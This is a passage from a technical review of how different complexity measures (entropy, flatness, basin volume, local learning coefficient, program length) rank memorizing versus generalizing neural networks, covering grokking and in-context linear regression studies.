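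To test whether entropy plays a causal role, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's during training. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also rescaled the weights to match the usual norm, so a different norm can't explain the delay. It is less clear whether entropy explains it. If the mixed examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the normalized entropy unchanged. Mixing also blurs every example that reaches the output layer, which could slow both learning and the fall in entropy.

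Low entropy isn't enough for generalization either. Truong and colleagues saw the entropy collapse in MLPs that never generalized, so a memorizing network can also look simple by this measure.

In these transformers, entropy fell an average of 1,020 steps before generalization, whereas in Mehendale and Chopra's, weight rank fell most sharply after it. The results may be compatible. The entropy study measured activations, recorded the first clear fall in entropy rather than the steepest, and dated generalization from 99% test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra measured weights and dated generalization from 95%, and the weight compression also began before test accuracy reached that level.

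### A switch between two generalizing solutions

The linear mapping number, a generalized count of linear pieces, is calculated with nearly the same entropy formula, applied to a network's function. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measure, for every pair of inputs, how close the output comes to changing linearly along the straight line between them. These measurements form a matrix, and the linear mapping number is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of the matrix's normalized eigenvalues. If the inputs form three equal groups, with perfectly linear behavior within each group and no linear relation between groups, the number is 3. For a purely linear network it is 1, however large the weights.

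On addition modulo 31, on combining permutations, and on XOR, the number fell between memorization and generalization, so it ranks the generalizing solution as simpler. In the XOR task, the network compares two five-digit binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits differ. After the network had generalized on this task, the number unexpectedly rose from 15 to 20 and then fell again, while the parameter norm showed no corresponding change.

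Liu and colleagues interpret this as a switch between two solutions that both generalize. A pair of binary digits can be (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1). A network can handle these as four separate cases, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case and need only three. With five digits, the first approach has 20 cases and the second has 15.

The match with the turning points is suggestive, but the researchers didn't inspect the network's mechanism. The definition also doesn't make clear why the cases should be added across digits, since three cases for each of five digits could equally combine into 3⁵ = 243 groups of inputs. The number depends on the layer as well. On modular addition, the change between memorization and generalization appeared only in the first hidden layer.

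If the interpretation is right, the network briefly moved from a simpler generalizing solution to a more complex one. A tradeoff based on this number could explain that step only if the more complex solution fitted the training data better. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the network may not handle the symmetry perfectly at first, so treating the four cases separately gives better results for a while.

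## Flatness and basin volume of memorizing and generalizing networks

Flatness and basin volume both describe how much a network's weights can change before its behavior does. A common claim is that generalizing solutions tolerate larger changes than memorizing ones, which would make them simpler by either measure. In the modular addition runs of Cullen and colleagues, the Hessian trace supported this claim up to the switch. Results from other experiments are more mixed.

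### Relative flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether a network has to reach a flat solution in order to generalize. Because ReLU rescaling can change ordinary flatness without changing the function, they used relative flatness, which combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights:

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

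Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of the layer's weight matrix, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. A large value means a sharp solution, despite the name.

Multiplying a layer's weights by α and its inputs by 1/α divides the layer's curvatures by α² and multiplies the products of its weights by α², so κ stays the same. In the two-weight network v·max(ux, 0), the output weight has curvature u², so κ = u²v². κ is 1 both at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, although the second setting is about 50 times sharper by Hessian trace.

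For the last layer of a classifier, Han and colleagues use a simpler formula, the average over training examples of

$$\|W\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2)\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where φ is the vector of features entering the layer and p the vector of predicted probabilities. The middle factor measures uncertainty. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on one answer.

Harwani (2026) points out in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* that this factor makes relative flatness depend on confidence. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and has $\|W\|^2\|\phi\|^2 = 1$, so that κ = 0.18. Doubling W doubles the logits without changing the network's answers, and κ falls to 0.096. Doubling W again lowers κ to 0.005.

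In the transformers that Han and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic, κ stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply around the time the networks generalized. The generalizing solution is simpler by this measure, but a change in the networks' confidence could account for part of the drop.

### Pushing networks away from flat solutions

Han and colleagues also tracked neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class gather around a single point. In the grokking runs, this clustering began during memorization, well before the networks generalized.

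To test whether networks need clustered features to generalize, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and rewarded it for keeping its features scattered. The features stayed scattered, κ stayed low, and test accuracy matched that of ordinary training, so clustering doesn't seem to be necessary. They also report that networks pushed toward clustering generalized equally well.

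They then rewarded networks for a high κ instead. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of the feature vector at 1 and capped the norm of the last layer's weights. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but test accuracy fell.

| Network and task | Ordinary test accuracy | Test accuracy with the reward | κ with the reward | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
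| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 film reviews | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 film reviews | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about its ordinary level, and κ on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.9. But they raised the learning rate and switched on weight decay at the same time, so removing the reward may not have been enough by itself.

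The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for these results, and the text of the paper calls relative flatness only "potentially necessary". An accuracy of 60% on ten classes is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the sharp network did generalize, only less well. With a reward ten times weaker, κ stayed high while accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter cap on the weights, κ was lower but still high, and accuracy was about 75%.

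The last column of the table suggests a further problem, because the CIFAR-10 network's κ came within 2% of its upper limit. With features of length 1, a weight norm of at most 50 and ten classes, κ can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. Getting this close to the limit requires both very large weights and very uncertain predictions. If the network treated all images alike, it gave the right class a probability of only about 22%, or about 42% without the softening that Han and colleagues apply when they compute κ.

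The reward could offset up to 22 units of loss, while a uniform guess over ten classes has a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3. The network was therefore probably far from a minimum of the ordinary training loss. Its poorer accuracy may come from learning to make uncertain predictions rather than from sharpness.

### Flat networks that memorize

Harwani tested the opposite intervention, pushing networks toward flat solutions with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM looks for weights within a distance ρ of the current ones where the loss is higher, and updates the network using the gradient there. This favors regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

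Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and 113. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone grokked, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did, with or without SAM. The averages for one-layer networks and modulus 113 follow.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Relative flatness κ | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 48.0 | 0.0021 |
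| SAM alone, ρ = 0.01 | 0 of 5 | 8.8 | 0.0007 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 9.2 | 0.055 |

Flatness is therefore not sufficient for generalization. The ranking also depends on which of the two measures is used. The generalizing networks were flatter than the unregularized networks by κ but about 26 times sharper by largest eigenvalue.

Both comparisons need some caution because the values varied widely between seeds, and the networks that failed to grok still had a test accuracy of about 31%, so they hadn't only memorized. Confidence again affects the comparisons, because very confident predictions flatten the cross-entropy loss and the logits can keep growing without weight decay.

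Harwani also analyzes two small ReLU networks whose complexity one can calculate exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one neuron per training example, which switches on only for that example. The generalizing network has four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. Harwani proves that both networks have the same Hessian trace, and that the generalizing network has the smaller norm once there are enough training examples.

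With d = 10, 100 training examples and weights at unit scale, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 9,200 | 16 |
| LLC | 50 | at most 18 |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.12 | at least 1 |

In the memorizing network, every example has its own direction in parameter space, with a curvature of 12/100. In the generalizing network, at least one neuron serves 25 or more examples, and their curvatures add up along a shared direction. The generalizing network is therefore sharper in its steepest direction, even though it is simpler by norm and LLC. This may be one reason the largest eigenvalue was higher in Harwani's generalizing transformers.

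Adding SAM to weight decay made networks grok in as little as a quarter of the epochs, though each SAM step needs an extra forward and backward pass. Harwani's explanation is that, at some step sizes, ordinary gradient descent stays at the memorizing solution but SAM moves away from it. In the example above, however, the generalizing network has the larger top eigenvalue, so at the same weight scale SAM would leave that solution too. The model doesn't yet explain why SAM should settle on the rule.

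### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Curvature describes the loss surface at a single point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the volume of the region in which a network's behavior stays almost the same, and how likely a random initialization is to land there.

They require the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the trained network's predictions to stay below 0.01 nats. Starting from the trained weights, they choose a random direction and search for the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches this limit. For a network with $n$ parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions. To get a probability, they replace $r^n$ with an integral of the initialization density along each line, which also keeps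 the result finite when some weights have no effect on behavior.

The large exponent makes the average hard to estimate. With a million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The few directions in which the region extends furthest dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate is still more likely to be far too low than far too high, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

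For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. A standard floating-point number takes only 32 bits to store, so either the estimated volume is still too small or the trained weights lie far from where initialization usually puts them.

### From volume to description length

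The bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993, converts a volume into a description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on 8,192 equally likely networks, of which 8 behave the way the sender wants. Naming one of the 8,192 takes 13 bits. Any of the 8 will do, so the sender can use the choice among them to send 3 bits of another message. Specifying the behavior therefore takes a net 10 bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its share of the networks, 8/8,192.

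With a Gaussian initialization of covariance Σ, and a sender who picks uniformly from a region A, the net cost is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim A}\!\left[\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta\right] - \log \mathrm{vol}(A) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is half the average squared norm in the region, with each squared weight divided by its variance at initialization. A network therefore has a short description if its region is large and close to the origin. Volume and parameter norm both contribute to the description length, so a larger parameter norm can offset the benefit of a larger volume.

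The LLC barely affects this measure. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the logarithm of the volume changed with a slope close to n/2, as in a regular model, where every solution has the same LLC. They suggest this is due to either the Gaussian prior or the use of KL divergence instead of the training loss. Two networks with the same architecture then differ only by a constant number of bits, which doesn't grow with the amount of data in the free-energy comparison.

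### Volumes of networks that do and don't generalize

Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, both trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, while the other, a "poisoned" network, was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller volume. By this measure it is more complex, which agrees with the usual claim.

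For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning held back learning at first and caused overfitting only later. Poisoning also gives a network an extra task, so some of the added complexity may come from misclassifying the poison images rather than from memorization itself.

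Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, make a comparison without this problem. They measured the ordinary volume, without weighting by initialization density, of the region around a network where the training loss stays below a threshold. Poisoned networks again had smaller volumes than normal ones, but so did networks trained on additional correctly labelled data. When the loss was measured on the same 60 images of handwritten digits, a network trained on only those images had a larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, although the larger dataset raises test accuracy from about 68% to 98%.

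A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned very little. Similarly, below the critical dataset size, the lookup table is simpler than the rule when ranked by parameter norm. Adding data shrinks the volume of a network that hasn't learned those data, often to zero, and among the networks that remain, the better one has the larger volume.

Fan and colleagues also tracked a network with one hidden layer as it grokked addition modulo 97. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, its training loss hardly changed and its test accuracy rose sharply, while its basin volume shrank steadily. The generalizing solution is therefore more complex by basin volume, which is the opposite of the ranking that DeMoss and colleagues found by compressing the weights. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness is only loosely related to complexity.

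The missing norm term might explain some of the disagreement. If the parameter norm falls during grokking, a description length based on a Gaussian prior could fall even as the volume shrinks. The result also concerns the region around one trained network, and there may be many such regions.

According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), an earlier study that treats grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass found that generalizing states have higher entropy, meaning they fill more of parameter space in total. The two findings are compatible if generalizing regions are each small but very numerous. For a theory of the switch, the total volume determines how probable generalization is under the posterior, while the size of one region matters more for whether training stays there.

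### Counting networks with binary weights

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize because well-generalizing solutions take up most of the parameter space that fits the training data. If this is true, a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data should generalize about as well as a trained one.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its data, and found that these networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated the density of solutions with methods from molecular dynamics, and mostly found the opposite. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, far fewer than Yang and colleagues.

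Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate dataset sizes. Their networks had about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, nearly all restricted to 1 or −1, so volume becomes a count of networks. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate this count for each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips the signs of a few weights at a time and favors moves to accuracy combinations it currently estimates to be rare, adjusting its estimates until it visits all combinations about equally often.

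The table shows the results for their base model. The "random" columns give the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

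With 30 examples, networks trained by gradient descent generalized much better than typical solutions, so volume can't explain why the trained networks generalized. With more data, the gap narrowed. This supports the explanation that the earlier tests disagreed because they used different amounts of data.

Between 30 and 300 examples, the gap narrowed for all three architectures on both datasets. The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples, where the gap widened in one of six cases for full-batch gradient descent and in three of six for mini-batch gradient descent. The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. On the digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On the clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

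Volume should matter more as data accumulate, because if every example must have a low loss, each new one can only remove networks from the set that fits. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue that the regions that fit the training and validation data shrink and increasingly coincide as the training data carry more information.

The number of examples is only a rough guide to that information. Tian and colleagues trained transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, keeping x + y and y + x on the same side of the split. These networks did not generalize, while networks trained on a random half did. A critical dataset size that counts x + y and y + x as separate examples would not distinguish the two splits.

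### Memorized text in the curvature spectrum

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied memorization and generalization inside a single network. They sorted the directions of its weight matrices by their average curvature over a large sample of data and checked which kinds of input used which directions.

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so they used the K-FAC approximation. For each weight matrix, K-FAC needs only two smaller matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output. Pairing an eigenvector of one with an eigenvector of the other gives a direction in weight space, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it.

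In one late layer of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

Merullo and colleagues then removed low-curvature directions from three late layers, keeping the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The share of memorized passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better). In an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for some of its training images, a similar edit cut the recall of those labels from 82% to 3.5% and raised validation accuracy from 67% to 72%.

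Part of this effect may not depend on curvature. Removing directions with small singular values, without using gradients, reduced word-for-word recall in the language model to 3.0%. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the image classifier, which gave the true label for 67% of the mislabelled images after that edit and 59% after the singular-value edit.

### One example against the average

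These results seem to contradict earlier findings that the loss is sharply curved around memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that those findings concern the loss on one example at a time. Different memorized examples are sharp in different directions, so the average loss over the data is nearly flat along each of those directions.

If only one example in 10,000 depends on a direction, and that example's loss has a curvature of 100 along it, the direction's curvature averaged over all examples is 100/10,000 = 0.01. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. The memorized example's direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the shared direction for that example, but 100 times flatter on average. Some of the earlier studies measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights, so they support the claim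 about weights only indirectly.

The result is also compatible with the claim that generalizing solutions are flatter, because that claim compares two networks, while Merullo and colleagues compare directions within one. A memorizing network can have a larger trace than a generalizing one if it has many slightly curved directions. But the result counts against using the largest eigenvalue to detect memorization, since shared mechanisms can produce the highest average curvature. Harwani's pair of small networks is an example.

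Low average curvature doesn't prove memorization. After the edit, the language model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced its pre-edit reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or computes it with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. If it computes it, an addition rule could end up in the same part of the spectrum as memorized text.

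The averaging also affects other complexity measures. The effective parameter count sums curvature over examples, so with a prior precision of 1, the memorized direction in the example above counts as 0.99 of a parameter, almost as much as the shared one. Each direction contributes ½ to the true LLC. But an LLC estimate with the sampler settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia would capture 9% of the shared direction's contribution and only 0.1% of the memorized one's. Such an estimate could make a solution that stores many separate examples look much simpler than it is.

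## In-context linear regression: local learning coefficient against program length

Two research groups trained transformers to do linear regression in context on a fixed list of tasks, and in both studies some networks approached ridge regression before they memorized the list. The groups explain this switch with different measures of complexity. Carroll and colleagues weigh the memorizing solution's lower loss against its local learning coefficient (LLC), while Wurgaft and colleagues weigh it against the size of a compressed program.

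### Two ways to predict the next output

In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a task is a set of eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each sequence has 16 examples. Each input is eight random numbers, and its output is the sum of those numbers weighted by the task's coefficients, plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The task diversity M is the number of tasks on the training list.

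The memorizing predictor gives every stored task $t_m$ a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples so far,

$$w_m \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

and averages the tasks with these weights. Ridge regression ignores the list and estimates the task as $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of X are the inputs so far. Both are Bayesian averages. The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is on the list, and ridge regression assumes only that it comes from the normal distribution.

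Suppose a task has a single coefficient and the list contains only the tasks 1 and 2. If the first example has input 1 and output 2, the memorizing estimate is 1.98 and the ridge estimate is 1.78. Now suppose the true task is 3, which is not on the list, and every example has input 1 and output 3. After one example, the memorizing estimate is 2.00 and the ridge estimate is 2.67. After 16 examples, the ridge estimate reaches 2.98, but the memorizing estimate cannot exceed 2.

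As the list grows, the memorizing predictor approaches ridge regression and the loss gap shrinks. Most of the gap comes from the first few predictions in a sequence, because after those, both methods have enough examples to identify the task.

### Which networks leave ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on lists of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and once with a fresh task for every sequence (M = ∞). All runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps. They used no weight decay, so the training objective did not penalize the parameter norm.

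| Task diversity M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |

For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression during training, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. At M = 6 and M = 8, the loss dipped only partially. On a task that was on every list, the networks' predictions moved straight toward those of the memorizing predictor when there were few tasks. With more tasks, their path bent further toward ridge regression before turning away.

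*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar dependence on task diversity in a much simpler model. The test loss eventually rises with few tasks but falls steadily with many, and higher-dimensional inputs require more tasks for comparable generalization.

### The LLC crosses over and then levels off

Carroll and colleagues' proposed explanation requires the memorizing solution to have a lower LLC than the generalizing solution on short lists and a higher LLC on longer ones.

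A large loss gap could also hide an early ridge phase on short lists, even if ridge regression were simpler there, but the gap alone is unlikely to explain why the phase appears as lists get longer. The formulas for the two predictors imply that the gap, averaged over possible lists, shrinks by less than a factor of three between M = 4 and M = 128, while the step with the lowest loss on new tasks moves from 40 to 14,700. A memorizing solution that starts out simple and grows more complex would help to explain the change.

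An abstract predictor has no LLC, so Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of fully trained networks, using those trained on short lists to represent the memorizing solution and the M = ∞ network to represent ridge regression. As predicted, the memorizing solution's LLC started below ridge regression's, rose with M, and passed it near the onset of transience.

The low-M estimates are the least reliable because their sampling chains had not fully converged. If the sampled loss was still rising, the memorizing solution's true LLC is higher than estimated, and the crossing occurs at a smaller M. The chains were generally too short to sample weakly constrained directions fully. With the sampler settings of Carroll and colleagues, a direction with curvature 0.1 in a bowl-shaped minimum would reach just under 40% of its full contribution to the LLC.

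The memorizing LLC stopped rising above M = 32, even though an exact copy of 128 tasks contains 1,024 coefficients and a copy of 32 tasks only 256. If each coefficient counted as one ordinary parameter, the LLC would rise by 384 from M = 32 to M = 128. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor.

The plateau also makes the timing harder to explain. If the LLC gap stays constant, only a smaller loss gap can delay the switch. Between M = 32 and M = 128, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks came 4.6 times later, which would require a loss gap about four times smaller. But according to the formulas for the two predictors, the loss gap shrinks by a factor of at most about 2.5. The comparison is rough because that step marks when a network starts to leave ridge regression rather than when the two solutions are equally favored.

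### How much a training sequence counts

A larger discrepancy appears if n in the free-energy comparison is the number of training sequences. After five examples, ridge regression still has no information about three of the eight dimensions of the task, while the memorizing predictor has almost always identified the task, even from a list of 128 tasks. At M = 128, the memorizing predictor's advantage over ridge regression is at least 40 nats over a whole sequence.

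By step 14,700, the network had trained on 15 million sequences, so the memorizing solution's total advantage was at least 600 million nats. An LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, and half is 1.325 million here, so the LLC penalty could be at most 1.325 million × log(15 million), or about 22 million nats. Taken literally, the comparison would have favored memorizing long before the network began to move away from ridge regression, whatever the true LLCs were.

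Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative match, so this calculation doesn't refute their account. But it means a quantitative version needs an exchange rate that gives each sequence much less weight than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

It is still unclear why the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge regression, contrary to the Bayesian prediction. Carroll and colleagues note that near the threshold, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum around step 30,000, long before the runs ended, which is evidence against too little training being the cause. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so limited capacity may contribute. Internal changes late in training might also make it harder for a network to learn anything new.

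Wurgaft and colleagues found some evidence that the move toward memorizing continues, but slowly. Their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing one faster. With a constant learning rate, however, some networks appeared to level off before fully memorizing. A decaying learning rate helped, but in the regression task it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

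### From file size to switch time

Wurgaft and colleagues studied networks on three tasks: linear regression, estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, and classifying items. A compressed file holds each predictor's Python code and any stored numbers, such as the task list. Its size in bits is $K_M$ for the memorizing predictor and $K_G$ for the generalizing one.

They assign each predictor a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where the fitted power β allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. Their exchange rate counts N training steps as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ steps of an ideal learner. With a loss gap of ΔL, the log-odds in favor of memorizing are

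$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\bigl(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\bigr).$$

The predicted switch is the step at which η is zero:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the complexity term is 100 nats, γΔL is 0.1 and α is 0.5. The switch comes at step 1,000² = 1 million. If a longer list doubles the complexity term and halves the loss gap, the switch takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times as many if α were 0.

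The formula also predicts the network's outputs as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 combinations of task and network settings. Each combination covered 11 task diversities and many checkpoints, and they held out a fifth of these conditions to test the fit.

The predictions matched the transformers closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. High scores are easier to reach where the two predictors give similar outputs, because the wrong blend of them then also fits well. A more demanding test compares the predicted weight of the memorizing predictor with the network's relative distance from the two predictors, and these correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. The fits exclude the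 very start of training, when neither predictor describes the network.

In the urn task, N* grew faster than linearly with diversity, as the formula predicts. To observe the switch with 256 and 512 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues used a decaying learning rate and trained for 2 million and 10 million steps. The last two switches they observed departed from the predicted curve, which they attribute to slower progress toward memorizing late in training.

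N* can also grow faster than linearly in M under complexity measures other than program length. Even if the complexity gap were constant, N* would grow as $M^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ if the loss gap fell in proportion to 1/M, which is faster than linear for any α between 0 and 1.

### What a fitted power can hide

The power β greatly changes the penalty. If the two files take 10,000 and 5,000 bits, the complexity gap is 5,000 bits with β = 1, about 29 bits with β = 0.5 and about 10 bits with β = 0.4.

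The fitted power β also has to account for the network's architecture, because the files are the same for every network. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP layers, the networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. An LLC estimate comes from a particular network, so it could in principle reveal this effect without a fitted power. But it requires first training a network that learns the solution, whereas program length is available for any predictor one can write down. Wurgaft and colleagues make this point about Carroll and colleagues' work, and also suggest that an architecture-dependent measure could improve their own account.

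Because the power β is fitted, any complexity measure equal to $K^c$ for some positive c gives exactly the same predictions as $K$ when its power is β/c. For long lists, the number of stored coefficients grows almost in proportion to the file size, so that count would probably fit about as well.

The ablations show that the formula needs its adjustable parameters, but not that compressed size is the right complexity measure. Without β, the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without α, the predicted networks memorized much too quickly. Repeating the fits with the number of tasks in place of compressed size would test the choice of measure more directly.

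Like rescaling, raising a measure to a positive power β can't correct a wrong ranking. It also can't make a constant quantity grow, so a penalty based on the LLC estimates of Carroll and colleagues would stay flat above M = 32 for any β.

The ranking did not work well at low diversity in the classification task with 16-dimensional items. The two predictors had similar losses and compressed code of about the same size, so the formula did not strongly favor either, but the transformers clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these three conditions. The fit improved, but the formula still gave memorizing too little weight at some low diversities. A likely reason is that copying a label from the context takes little code in Python but is harder for a transformer to learn.

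Program length thus did not rank the memorizing solution as clearly simpler at low diversity until the researchers adjusted it by hand. In linear regression, each stored task adds eight numbers, or 256 bits at 32-bit precision. The memorizing file can be smaller only if its code is shorter than the ridge regression code by more than the size of the task list. A wrong ranking would be harder to notice in regression, because memorizing a short list also lowers the loss considerably. The LLC gave the expected order in regression without adjustment, although its low-M estimates are uncertain.

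Both accounts are based mainly on the number of stored tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* reports that transformers memorized much later when the researchers removed the higher-order statistics of the task list without changing the number of tasks. This fits the paper's interpretation of ridge regression as the memorizing solution restricted to the list's mean and covariance. A file containing the modified tasks need not be larger, so program length would predict the same switch time unless the loss gap also changed. The LLC depends on the training data and could in principle differ between the two lists, but this has yet to be measured.

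### Falling LLC, rising norm

As a network trains, its LLC and parameter norm can even change in opposite directions, one indicating a simpler network and the other a more complex one. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, with a new regression task for every sequence. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC levelled off.

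| Steps | Estimated LLC | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | rises | predicts about zero for every input |
| 1,000–40,000 | rises | learns to use the examples in the sequence |
| 40,000–320,000 | falls, in two stages | improves on typical sequences, worsens on unusually large inputs |

While the LLC fell, the parameter norm rose. By the LLC the network was becoming simpler, and by its raw norm more complex.

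Hoogland and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the fall in the LLC. Many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero, so the network's prediction depended on only a few dimensions of its internal state. Weights that feed only into the unused dimensions no longer affect the output, which lowers the LLC. The remaining weights can still grow, so the norm can rise while the LLC falls. Statistics based on the Hessian did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did.

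This network had no task list to memorize, so the disagreement is about how one generalizing solution develops, not how it compares with a memorizing one. It still complicates the explanation of transience. If both the loss and the LLC fall, the later solution is better on both measures, so the tradeoff between them doesn't explain why the network learned the more complex version first. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem.

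In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the LLC similarly fell late in training at every M. Their main comparison uses LLCs from the end of training, after this fall, but many of the switches happened much earlier. When they tracked the LLC throughout training, it spiked for some of the smaller intermediate lists at about the time the networks moved away from ridge regression, which fits a change to a more complex solution. For longer lists the spike was weak or absent, perhaps because the general fall hid it.

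### When the two solutions are different mechanisms

Each account gives a solution a single complexity penalty, regardless of how the network learns it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a related task in which the memorizing and generalizing solutions use different circuits. The network has to predict the next state in a sequence generated by one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

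The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts whatever tended to follow them. The memorizing circuit averages information about pairs of neighboring states into one vector, uses the vector to identify the chain, and retrieves that chain's stored transition probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain.

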